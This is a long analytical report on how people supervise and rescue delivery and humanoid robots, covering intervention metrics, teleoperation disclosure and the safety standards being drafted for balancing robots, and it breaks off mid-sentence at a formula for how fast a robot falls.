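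Yet Woowa may need fewer operators. When one person could supervise two or three robots, four robots required two people on duty. Now one person can cover more than 20. Most of that gain must come from no longer watching the robots continuously, since the number of interventions has gone up. A company can make that change only once, and after that the supervision ratio can rise much further only if the robots need less help or operators can answer each request faster.

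Serve's record is a reason for caution about optimistic claims. In January 2022, Serve Robotics (2022) announced that its newest robots had reached Level 4 and could "operate routinely without human intervention". Nearly five years later, according to Rojas, it announced that a new navigation model had cut supervisor interventions by a third in its early rollout. The cut is encouraging, but supervisors were still intervening often enough to make it worth announcing. Like Woowa, Serve reported the change but not the underlying rate.

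The intervention rate can rise again when robots move to a new place. *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Serve's robots had difficulties when the company took them from Los Angeles to Miami Beach. If a company keeps expanding, its overall rate could therefore stay flat for years, because each launch would offset the robots' improvement in existing districts.

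A better study would track the same routes or products over time, with the same rule for when a person steps in. It would report interventions per delivery or pick, the staff minutes they took, and the failures nobody caught. Luo and colleagues published intervention rates of this kind for their experiments. Woowa and Serve have published relative changes, but neither has released the figures outsiders would need to tell whether those changes came from better robots, different monitoring or easier routes.

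Woowa's robots now deliver only to the ground floor, but the company is exploring deliveries to individual doorsteps in apartment buildings, where the robots would have to use lifts and pass through shared entrances. Kim told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that he expects the business to be profitable at 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per operator, that fleet would need 100 to 150 people on duty at once, and more if lifts and doors bring back the kinds of requests for help that the robots have learned to avoid on the street.

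## Humanoid robots in factories and warehouses: where they work and who steps in

A humanoid robot is roughly the size and shape of a person, with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, so it can work in aisles and at machines built for people. In *Are Humanoid Robots about to take over carmaking?* (Automotive Manufacturing Solutions), Mike Wilson of Britain's Manufacturing Technology Centre said this makes humanoids useful mainly in existing plants. In a new factory, he would use simpler industrial robots, which cost far less.

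Few humanoid robots work in factories or warehouses yet. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were actually working. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, cites this estimate and adds that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

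The humanoid robots in use mostly move objects between fixed points in areas that people stay out of, so they can usually wait for help without endangering anyone, as a fenced-off picking arm can. It is much harder to find out how often they need help.

### Totes, baskets and sheet metal

| Robot and site | Task | Working time | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia | Moves plastic boxes called totes | Since June 2024; hours not published | More than 100,000 totes |
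| Digit, Schaeffler car-parts factory in Cheraw, South Carolina | Carries 11 kg baskets of metal parts | Two four-hour shifts a day | Not published |
| Figure 02, BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina | Loads sheet-metal parts | Ten-hour shifts over ten months; about 1,250 running hours | 90,000 parts |
| G2, seat-belt component production in China | Handles a seat-belt component | One eight-hour trial | 2,283 tasks |

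Agility Robotics makes Digit, a 65 kg two-legged robot, in Oregon. At the Georgia warehouse of GXO, a contract warehouse operator, Digit lifts totes on and off small mobile robots, loads totes onto conveyors and stacks them on the floor, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Digit humanoid passes 100000 tote milestone in live GXO implementation*.

Digit's job at Schaeffler is simpler. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the robot carrying baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor, a trip of about a minute. Digit recharges between shifts. Agility's engineers map the site beforehand and specify what the robot should pick up, where to find it, and where to put it down. At the time of the Journal's report, Digit could not detect people nearby, so it worked behind a plexiglass barrier.

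New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that every Digit robot now in use works in a cage or a separate zone. The robots therefore share a building with people but not a work area, although Agility's co-founder, Shelton (2026), told US senators in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* that the company's customers use them "alongside human coworkers".

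These fleets are very small. Agility's October 2026 investor slides list three robots at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, according to Nexithon Technologies, although Schaeffler said in July that it had three in its US plants. In early 2027, GXO plans to add Digit robots at warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). It will start with the current model, Digit 4, and later move to Digit 5, which has a new safety system.

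BMW's programme with the Californian company Figure produced the most detailed totals. The Figure 02 robot handled 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. It ran for 1,250 hours, handling an average of one part every 50 seconds. If it worked every weekday for ten months, it ran for about six hours of each ten-hour shift. It may have spent the other four waiting for the production line, under repair or switched off. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for how ready the robot was.

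BMW has since started working in Leipzig with Aeon, a wheeled humanoid from the Swedish group Hexagon. The president of Hexagon's robotics business told Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, that one of Aeon's tasks is to carry a spoiler about 30 metres from one line to another.

The Chinese example is a trial of one shift. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 finished its 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the production cycle from 18 seconds to 12.9. The figures are consistent: 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds, so the robot can hardly have paused. That is a strong result for one day, but by the 3/*n* rule the true error rate could still be as high as one in 760, or three errors a shift. A longer run would also include worn grippers, badly placed parts and other problems that a company can keep out of a single prepared shift.

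### No denominator

It is hard to tell from the GXO total how fast the robots worked. A robot that moved one tote a minute could move 100,000 in about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of eight-hour weekdays. Agility announced the milestone in November 2025, 17 months after the robots started. If three robots had worked eight-hour weekdays throughout, each would have moved only one tote about every five minutes. But the number of robots may have varied, and a warehouse doesn't always have totes to move. GXO was still using the same "more than 100,000" in October 2026, so the figure doesn't show how many totes the robots moved in the past year.

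Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If each tote counts as one task, that is about 2,000 errors in 100,000 totes, or one every 50 minutes at one tote a minute. Digit may correct some of these by trying again, and a person may have to deal with the rest. "While on-task" also seems to exclude time when the robot has stopped, which is when it is most likely to need a person.

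Agility's total of 65,000 operating hours, across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*), also doesn't show how often people stepped in. Everything the company has published is consistent with one intervention an hour, or 65,000 in total, and with one every 40 hours, or about 1,600.

Nexithon Technologies found that nobody publishes Digit's uptime, the share of its tasks that need a person, or the number of totes each robot handles per hour. The published totals for Figure 02 at BMW also leave out interventions. The success rates available for the Chinese deployments are a little more informative. Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, according to the state news agency Xinhua, but this rate doesn't show whether a worker stepped in or the robot tried again in the other 3% of cases.

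Manufacturers know that human intervention is an important measure. Hexagon, for example, treats it and cycle time as its two main measures of a robot. The two should be considered together because a robot can achieve a fast cycle time if someone quickly corrects each of its mistakes.

Companies using humanoids in factories would have a weaker case than robotaxi operators did for arguing that intervention rates aren't comparable, because a factory task stays the same for months and the customer can count every stop. Schaeffler could publish interventions per 1,000 baskets, and readers would understand that the figure doesn't describe humanoids in general.

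### Training, rescuing and lifting

People can be involved with a humanoid in three quite different ways, and publicity often merges them.

Some teleoperation is done to collect training data, such as recordings for imitation learning. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. Apptronik, a Texas company that makes the humanoid Apollo, opened a 90,000-square-foot "Robot Park" in Austin to collect such data with Google DeepMind, according to Abdullahi's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (2026). The human is meant to be in control the whole time in this work, so it should not be counted as the robot failing.

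In remote recovery, someone elsewhere helps a working robot that has got stuck. Agility Robotics offers remote monitoring, support and maintenance for Digit through its fleet software, Arc. "Support" could mean anything from reading an error code to steering the robot's arms, a difference much like that between Waymo's advisers and Tesla's remote drivers. Customers need to know which kind of support they are getting, because it largely determines how many robots one person can look after.

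Attackers can also exploit remote access. Shelton told the senators that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that let someone control it remotely. Agility competes with Chinese manufacturers, so it benefits from this warning, but Tesla's remotely driven robotaxis carry the same risk.

Finally, workers on site reset the robot, pick up what it dropped or lift it off the floor, much as a field crew does for a robotaxi. A 65 kg robot is too heavy for one worker to lift safely. At Schaeffler, the worker who used to carry the baskets was promoted to a supervisory job. If that job includes restarting Digit several times a shift, the robot has replaced less labour than it appears to have.

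Suppose that in one shift a remote operator helps a robot twice, for a minute each time, and workers on site reset it three times, for five minutes each. The manufacturer could accurately report two remote interventions, while the factory would count five interventions and 17 minutes of staff time, most of it from its own employees. If another person spent the day teleoperating an identical robot to collect data, a visitor might conclude that humans control all of these robots. A useful report would give the number and length of interventions separately for remote and on-site staff, and exclude teleoperation done to collect data.

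### Who is controlling the robot in the video?

Confusion over these roles has led to a dispute about demonstrations. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a hand at the edge of the frame making matching movements, and Musk added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously.

Many videos still don't indicate who is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six manufacturers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, and one from the Chinese company AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five had no label, and Token Runner could not check the last. None indicated when a person was steering. The selection is small and comes from a little-known website, and a missing label doesn't prove that anyone was teleoperating the robot. The Chinese manufacturer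 Unitree, for example, labelled one video "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on its newest robot's launch video, which received more than 14 million impressions on X.

The best-known argument is about NEO, a home robot from 1X. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it in October 2025, a 1X employee in another room was operating it with a headset and controllers. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, reacting to the Journal's video, pointed out that 1X had labelled only two scenes in its launch video as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes.

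Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, replied that every action shown as AI in that video was "100% autonomous". He said the company hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work. 1X openly offers teleoperation as part of the product. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, its owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide the robot through it, and the robot learns from the session.

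That is a fair answer to the charge of deception, since 1X told both the reporter and its customers that people would be involved. Those disclosures are less useful to viewers who see an unlabelled clip and reasonably assume the robot is working alone.

Figure has gone further by explaining how it counts attempts in which a human intervenes. In September 2026, it tested a new model in 30 homes that the robot had never been in. If a human had to intervene for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure, so the success rate doesn't include rescued attempts. Training on videos of people raised that rate from 9% to 56%. Figure measured this itself, and in homes rather than factories. Even the better model failed 44% of the time, which is a useful corrective to Figure's videos.

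A teleoperated demonstration can show that a robot's hardware is good enough for a task, but it provides no evidence that the robot can do the task alone. If a person can fold a shirt through the robot's hands, the motors, joints and cameras are good enough for that task, and the remaining problem is mostly software. This is progress, since Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, considers better hands more important than athletic ability. He told Brady (2026), in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, that humanoid hands had only recently become able to spread their fingers.

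Even an accurate "autonomous" label on a video doesn't show how reliable the robot is, since a robot that succeeds only once in five attempts can still produce a perfect clip. To judge whether it is ready for a factory, a buyer needs to know how many attempts the company filmed and what happened in the ones it didn't show.

Undisclosed teleoperation is more likely to mislead investors and the public than a customer such as GXO, whose staff can watch the robot all day. But a customer can still pass on a misleading figure, as GXO's 100,000 totes could include some that a person helped to move. A count of totes moved without help would be better evidence, even if it were much smaller.

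### Up to 1,000 robots, if the trials succeed

GXO's November 2026 agreement with Apptronik shows how a company can write staged autonomy into a purchase. The agreement is a letter of intent, and GXO doesn't have to take any of the 1,000 robots reported in headlines unless the trials succeed. Even 1,000 would be few for a company with more than 1,000 sites and 150,000 employees.

Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) sets out the terms, which build on earlier work:

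1. **Research.** GXO and Apptronik began working together in 2024, with a research programme in two phases. They have since evaluated Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Robot Park.
2. **Trials in working warehouses.** From 2027, Apollo will try several kinds of work, including picking goods, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting.
3. **A decision on each task.** The companies will assess each use against targets for productivity, safety and operations that they have agreed together, and decide which to introduce first.
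4. **First deployment.** If the robots meet the targets, GXO will start using them commercially in North America in late 2027.
5. **Expansion.** The companies then intend to work towards as many as 1,000 robots worldwide over four years.

The trials must show that Apollo meets the safety, security and technical requirements for large-scale use, and that it can work alongside GXO's employees and existing machines. The companies have not published the specific targets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "safety" means no injuries, no falls or no contact with a person, or how much human help a robot may receive and still pass.

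Judging each task separately makes sense because a robot that is good at moving totes may be poor at packing. Under the agreement, GXO can approve one task without the other, much as California's DMV can approve city streets but not freeways. However, the DMV must give public notice before granting a deployment permit, while GXO and Apptronik set the test and judge the result in private.

GXO does have reasons to be strict. It would operate the robots among its own employees, and it can choose another manufacturer. Kelleher told Brady that GXO is running pilots with five humanoid manufacturers. This gives GXO some of the influence PACCAR had when it got Aurora to put observers back in its lorries. Kelleher has also admitted that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids. But GXO has promised investors faster growth, and announcing 1,000 robots is good publicity for both companies whether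 or not the robots arrive.

Under "robots as a service", a customer pays to use a robot instead of buying it, so Apptronik loses income if GXO sends Apollo back. Apptronik therefore has a good reason to fix failures, but it has less reason to reduce the work that falls to GXO's staff unless the agreed targets include that work.

Apollo has reached 96% of the human baseline in tests of tasks such as kitting (gathering the parts for one order), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Suppose a person gathers 100 items an hour and the robot gathers 96 while it is running. If the robot gets stuck once an hour and a worker needs five minutes to free it, it gathers only 88. The worker also loses five minutes of picking, or about eight items, so the net gain is about 80 items an hour rather than 96. It would be useful for GXO to disclose whether Apollo's 96% already includes such stops.

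The trials can measure productivity well, because a robot performs thousands of tasks a week. They will provide much less information about rare, dangerous failures, such as falling over or dropping a heavy case on someone. If GXO ran ten robots on eight-hour weekdays for nine months, about 15,000 hours, without such a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000 hours by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots on the same shifts would have about 400 of these failures in the roughly two million hours it ran each year.

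The risk of injury from those failures would depend mainly on whether people were nearby. The agreement aims to add robots and bring them closer to employees, and GXO would learn more by making these changes one at a time. If it expanded the fleet behind barriers first, most of the early failures would damage a robot or a case of goods, and GXO would have evidence from far more hours of operation before it let anyone work within the robots' reach.

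## Safety rules for humanoid robots

Before a company lets people work within a humanoid's reach, it needs to know that the robot can stop without hurting them. Factories have well-established rules for stopping robots safely, but most of those rules depend on the machine staying upright when its power goes off.

### How a factory robot stops safely

Industrial robot safety starts with a risk assessment. For each task, engineers list what could go wrong, how badly it could injure someone and how often people are nearby, then choose protection to match. The main international standard, ISO 10218, allows several kinds:

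- **Fences.** A barrier keeps people out, and the robot stops if someone opens the gate. The robot itself doesn't need to detect anyone.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person can reach it.
- **Force limits.** The robot may touch people, but only gently. A 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, allows a steady force of 140 newtons on the chest or hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg.

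ISO 10218 now includes the force rules, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*. Experts are revising the injury data behind those rules in a project that began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

Any of these measures may trigger a protective stop, which is automatic, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. Ordinary control software can have bugs, so a separate safety controller usually performs the protective stop. Standards grade the controller's reliability from performance level a to e. For level d, the second highest, heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives a 0.00001% to 0.0001% chance of a dangerous failure per hour, or at most about one per million hours.

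For speed and separation monitoring, engineers calculate how much distance the robot must keep. A simplified version of the formula is:

*S* = *v*(*r* + *s*) + *ur* + *b* + *m*

Here *v* is the person's walking speed, usually assumed to be 1.6 metres per second, *u* is the robot's speed, *r* is the system's reaction time, *s* is the robot's stopping time, *b* is its stopping distance, and *m* is a margin for sensor error. For example, a hypothetical robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 20 centimetres. With a 20-centimetre margin, it must begin to stop when the person is 1.3 metres away.

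### Why cutting the power isn't enough

A typical factory arm has brakes that hold its joints in place when the power goes off. A humanoid on two legs is an actively balanced robot, which stays upright only while its motors and controller keep correcting its posture. If its joints lock in the middle of a step, it topples and may land on someone or drop what it is carrying.

Limiting the force of a robot's hand can make its touch safe but doesn't protect a person the robot falls on. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg. If an eighth of that weight rested on someone's chest, the force would be about 158 newtons, which is above the limit of 140, and the impact of the fall would be far worse.

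The risk of falling also increases the distance the robot must keep from people. If a walking robot moves as fast as the arm in the example but takes 1.5 seconds to stop and travels 75 centimetres in that time, the distance grows from 1.3 metres to about 3.6. If the robot might still topple after stopping, engineers have to add its height, which for Digit 5 brings the total to about 5.4 metres. A robot that had to stop whenever someone came that close would get little done in a busy warehouse.

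Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot to reduce risk, but this created a new risk because the robot fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0:** the machine loses power immediately.
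- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power on.

Agility moved the safety controller into the robot and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which works even when communication fails. It also gave on-site workers a control pendant. These changes are a clear improvement, but a controlled stop needs working motors, a charged battery and software that can still balance the robot. If a leg motor fails mid-step, the robot may fall even if the safety controller triggers the stop correctly. Buyers therefore need more evidence than a good performance level for the controller.

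Agility concluded that these changes were still not enough to protect people nearby, and it kept its robots behind barriers.

### What the existing standards leave out

A humanoid in a factory is partly a robot arm and partly a vehicle, and no published ISO safety standard covers the combination. In 2025, MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, circulated a proposal for a new standard that set out the gap:

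| Standard | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot's mobility |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Machines that need active control to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as mobility aids | Industrial workplaces |

In a study of humanoid standards, the engineering association IEEE (2025) also found that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still.

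The gap doesn't make humanoids unlawful, since these standards are voluntary. A company can assess the risks, apply suitable rules from each standard and fence off the robot. But without a common standard, one manufacturer may test its robot by cutting the power in the middle of a step, another may test its own only when it is standing still, and both can call their robots safe.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

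The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would cover a humanoid in a warehouse but not the same robot in a shop or a home.

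ISO's public summary includes all significant hazards, in normal use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. This must include falling, but the summary gives no limit on how often a robot may fall and no test for whether it can stop safely. Novanta takes part in the drafting, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains that the drafting group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. For example, a rule could require that a robot losing power not land on anyone. One manufacturer might meet it by making the robot sit down first, and another by keeping people further away.

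This approach suits a technology that is changing quickly, but only if the standard also specifies how to test the outcome. Manufacturers, including Agility, are helping to write the standard. They know the most about how these robots fail, but they also have a reason to prefer tests their own robots can pass.

The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are "solely" under an operator's control. It would therefore cover a humanoid that walks by itself and gets occasional remote help, but not one that a person steers everywhere, even though the second could fall just as easily. A company that teleoperates humanoids to collect training data may need other rules for that work.

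In June 2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, where the committee begins to review it, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. According to Novanta, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. This is more credible than the 2027 estimate from Humanoid Liability, a website with no evident role in the process. A separate second part will cover how to install these robots in a particular workplace. Customers may need that part most, because the layout of the site largely determines whether a falling robot can hurt someone.

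### Europe: what a remote supervisor may do

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027. Unlike an ISO standard, it is binding, so manufacturers must meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine in the EU.

Several of the general requirements are hard for a walking robot to meet. For instance, a power cut or lost network connection must not create a dangerous situation, and no moving part of the machine or object it is holding may fall. A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails would seem to break this rule unless something else keeps people safe.

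The Regulation also has new rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which works within its area without constant input from an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", through which a remote person checks on it from time to time. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association CEMA, describes the basic arrangement, in which the machine sends information and alerts and the supervisor can stop or restart it. The supervisor may also move it to a safe position. The Regulation allows these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working.

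Applied to a humanoid, the rules seem to work out like this:

| Remote person's action | Part of the supervisory function? |
|---|---|
| Receives an alert and looks through the cameras | Yes |
| Stops or restarts the robot | Yes |
| Walks the robot out of an aisle to a safe place | Yes |
| Marks on an image which box to pick up | Unclear |
| Steers the arms to pick up a dropped part and finish the job | No |
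| Teleoperates the robot for a whole shift to collect data | No |

It is unclear how the safety rules apply when a remote operator marks a box for the robot. The mark gives the robot information without controlling its movement, but it goes beyond stopping, starting and making the robot safe. Regulators will probably have to settle this, since such advice is one of the most useful kinds of remote help.

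Teleoperation is allowed, but a person who steers the robot's work is an operator rather than a supervisor, so the rules for remotely controlled machinery apply. Those rules require a mobile machine to stop automatically and immediately if its driver loses control or the signal fails. A wheeled machine can brake, but a humanoid may need another step or two to stop without falling. A manufacturer offering both supervision and teleoperation should treat them as separate modes, each with its own risk assessment.

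Germany's technical supervisor for driverless cars has a similar role but can also approve a manoeuvre that lets the car continue its trip, while the machinery supervisor's powers mainly serve to make the machine safe. The Regulation sets no supervision ratio, but it forbids the machine to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. A network failure could therefore stop every humanoid in a warehouse at once, and each would have to stop without falling.

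Manufacturers normally use European "harmonised" standards to interpret such broad requirements. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, these standards provide most of the technical detail. A machine that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. European bodies plan to adopt ISO 25785-1 for this purpose, but *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists it only as a new project without harmonised status. If the ISO text arrives in mid-2028, anyone selling a walking humanoid in Europe in 2027 will have to justify the design without it.

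The Regulation also requires an outside assessment when machine-learning software with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. It is less clear whether this rule covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. I think outside assessment would be sensible for such a network too, because missing a crouching worker is dangerous whether or not the network is still learning.

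There is no sign of a postponement. In October 2026, Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) reported that the Cypriot labour inspectorate still expected the rules to apply from January. It gave the Regulation's original date of 14 January, which was later corrected to 20 January. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that products lawfully on the market before then remain lawful. This applies to individual machines rather than models, so a Digit first sold in Europe in March 2027 must meet the new rules even if an identical one arrived in 2026.

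### American workplaces

The United States has no comparable approval for a humanoid before it goes on sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machinery and shutting off its energy before repairs. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. Voluntary industry standards help show which hazards employers should recognise and what they can do about them.

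American industry groups are also writing R15.108, a technical report on balancing robots, and Agility is contributing to it. Until that report or the ISO standard is ready, the employer has to judge whether a humanoid needs a fence. A cautious employer will keep one, but a company under pressure to fit more robots into a building may decide it doesn't need one. OSHA may learn of that decision only after an injury or a complaint.

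According to New Market Pitch, Digit passed a safety inspection by an OSHA-recognised private testing laboratory at a customer's site in November 2025. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's word. However, Digit worked apart from people at the time, so the inspection can't show that it would be safe beside them.

Before reaching into a machine to repair it, workers usually shut off its power and lock the switch. A walking robot could fall when its power is shut off, so someone has to lower it to the floor or attach it to a support first.

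### Digit 5 and the missing fence

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, gave a commercial reason for this in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), saying that a warehouse can't put each of 150 robots in a 10-by-20-foot plexiglass enclosure. Those enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres). They would also stop the robots from moving between jobs, and that ability is one of the main reasons to buy a humanoid. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, argued in OEM Magazine's *Live from the Humanoid Robot Forum Day One* (2026) that engineers can't assess the safety of such a robot one workstation at a time.

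Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety". This means that people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance, so it is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to a robot that may touch its coworkers. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) describes three new functions, which would work together roughly as follows:

1. **Detect.** AI software and several types of sensor watch continuously for people.
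2. **Warn.** Lights, sounds and other visual signals show nearby workers what the robot is about to do.
3. **Respond.** If someone comes too close, a separate safety controller starts a graded response. The robot can move out of the way, stop, or lower itself into a squat or sitting position.

Sitting could give a humanoid something like a minimal risk condition, because a seated robot has less far to fall. For this to work, the robot must stay put if its power fails after it sits. Sitting down also takes time, so the robot has to detect people early enough to finish before they reach it.

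In October, Agility partnered with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls, to add another layer of protection. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a human manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't. For example, a camera above a blind corner could detect a worker before the robot does. The pendant is less useful against a sudden fault, because the manager would have to be watching the right robot when the fault occurred.

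Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, said in an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that safety around people is a hard problem, "but we have solved it". Agility may have a design it believes will work, but outside certification is a separate step. NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the computer for Digit's human detection, announced in June 2026 that the two companies would use an NVIDIA laboratory to check Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity "before final third-party certification". The certification company TÜV Rheinland was also inspecting NVIDIA's computer and software. Even if those parts pass, somebody still has to assess the whole robot, including how it balances and what happens when it can't. Accounts of the September launch don't mention a completed certification.

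The schedule has also slipped. In November 2025, Agility was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. In August 2026, it still planned to send early units to customers that December (eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). By September, early access had moved to the first half of 2027 and general sales to the end of that year. Agility has a strong reason to finish, because more than $300 million in orders depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates.

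Agility's 65,000 hours of operation with earlier robots are only modest evidence that Digit 5 is safe. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, the true rate could be as high as one in about 22,000 hours by the 3/*n* rule. Demonstrating level d from operating experience alone would take around three million hours without a dangerous failure. The earlier robots were also lighter, had differently shaped legs and could not detect people, so those hours provide no evidence about most of the new safety system.

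Level d is also less reassuring in a large fleet. If Diez's 150 robots each worked 20 hours a day, which Digit 5's fast-charging battery is meant to allow, they would run for about 1.1 million hours a year. At the worst rate that level d permits, the fleet would have about one dangerous failure of a safety function a year. Injuries should be rarer, because someone would also have to be in the way before the fault was detected. But the performance level mainly describes faults in the safety system. Even when the hardware works correctly, a network can fail to recognise a worker who is bending behind a pallet or carrying a large box.

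Agility recognises this difference. It is contributing to a separate standard on the use of AI in safety functions, and argues that manufacturers should measure how often their models fail and keep checking them after deployment. Agility could do much of this work before removing any fences. Digit 5 could first work behind barriers with its detection switched on, while separate sensors record everyone who walks past. Agility could then count the people the robot failed to detect without putting them at risk, and use staged tests for unusual postures and sudden faults.

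Cautious detection also reduces the time a robot spends working. If someone walks past every two minutes and each stop lasts 15 seconds, the robot loses an eighth of its working time. A customer who sees it stop for people who were never in danger will want it to be less sensitive, much as Uber held back braking in its test cars to avoid reacting to false alarms. Customers should not be able to change the sensitivity without a new risk assessment.

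A humanoid on a wide wheeled base can stay upright without power, which makes a fall much less likely. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A buyer should have a good reason to choose legs for a flat warehouse floor.

### The Figure lawsuit

While standards are incomplete, safety depends largely on whether a manufacturer listens to its own safety engineers. A lawsuit accuses Figure, which supplied the robot for BMW's Spartanburg factory, of failing to listen to its engineers.

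Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* dates the firing to September 2025 and reports his warning that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Investors valued Figure at $39 billion that September, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025).

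Figure denies the claims. According to The Rundown Robotics, the company said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would contest the case in court. No ruling or settlement has become public, so his account remains an allegation.

Ordinary industrial arms are also strong enough to fracture a skull, so factories keep them behind fences. The more serious allegation is that Figure rejected measures to control the danger from its robot. If the case reaches trial, the most useful evidence would be Gruendel's proposals, executives' stated reasons for their decisions, and any test results on how hard the robot can strike a person.

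## Whether a remote person can take over a humanoid in time

Whether a remote person can take over a humanoid in time depends mostly on what has gone wrong. A humanoid that can't grip a box may be able to stand and wait several minutes for help, but one that has lost its balance will be on the floor in less than two seconds.

| Failure | Time available | Can a remote person handle it? |
|---|---|---|
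| Losing balance | About 1 second, often less | No |
| Touching or hitting a person | Tenths of a second | No |
| Dropping a part | Under half a second until it lands, then minutes | They can't prevent the drop, but they can pick the part up |
| Failed grasp | Minutes | Yes |
| Unclear instruction | Minutes or longer | Yes, often by advice alone |

The minutes in the last three rows are available only if the robot keeps itself upright. A slow failure can also turn into a fast one. If one end of an 11 kg basket slips out of the robot's grip, the load shifts and the robot may start to topple before anyone has opened the video feed.

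### How fast a humanoid falls

The simplest model of a falling robot is an inverted pendulum, a weight on a rigid rod that pivots at the ankles. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small angles, a robot that starts at rest with a lean of *θ*₀ has this lean after *t* seconds:

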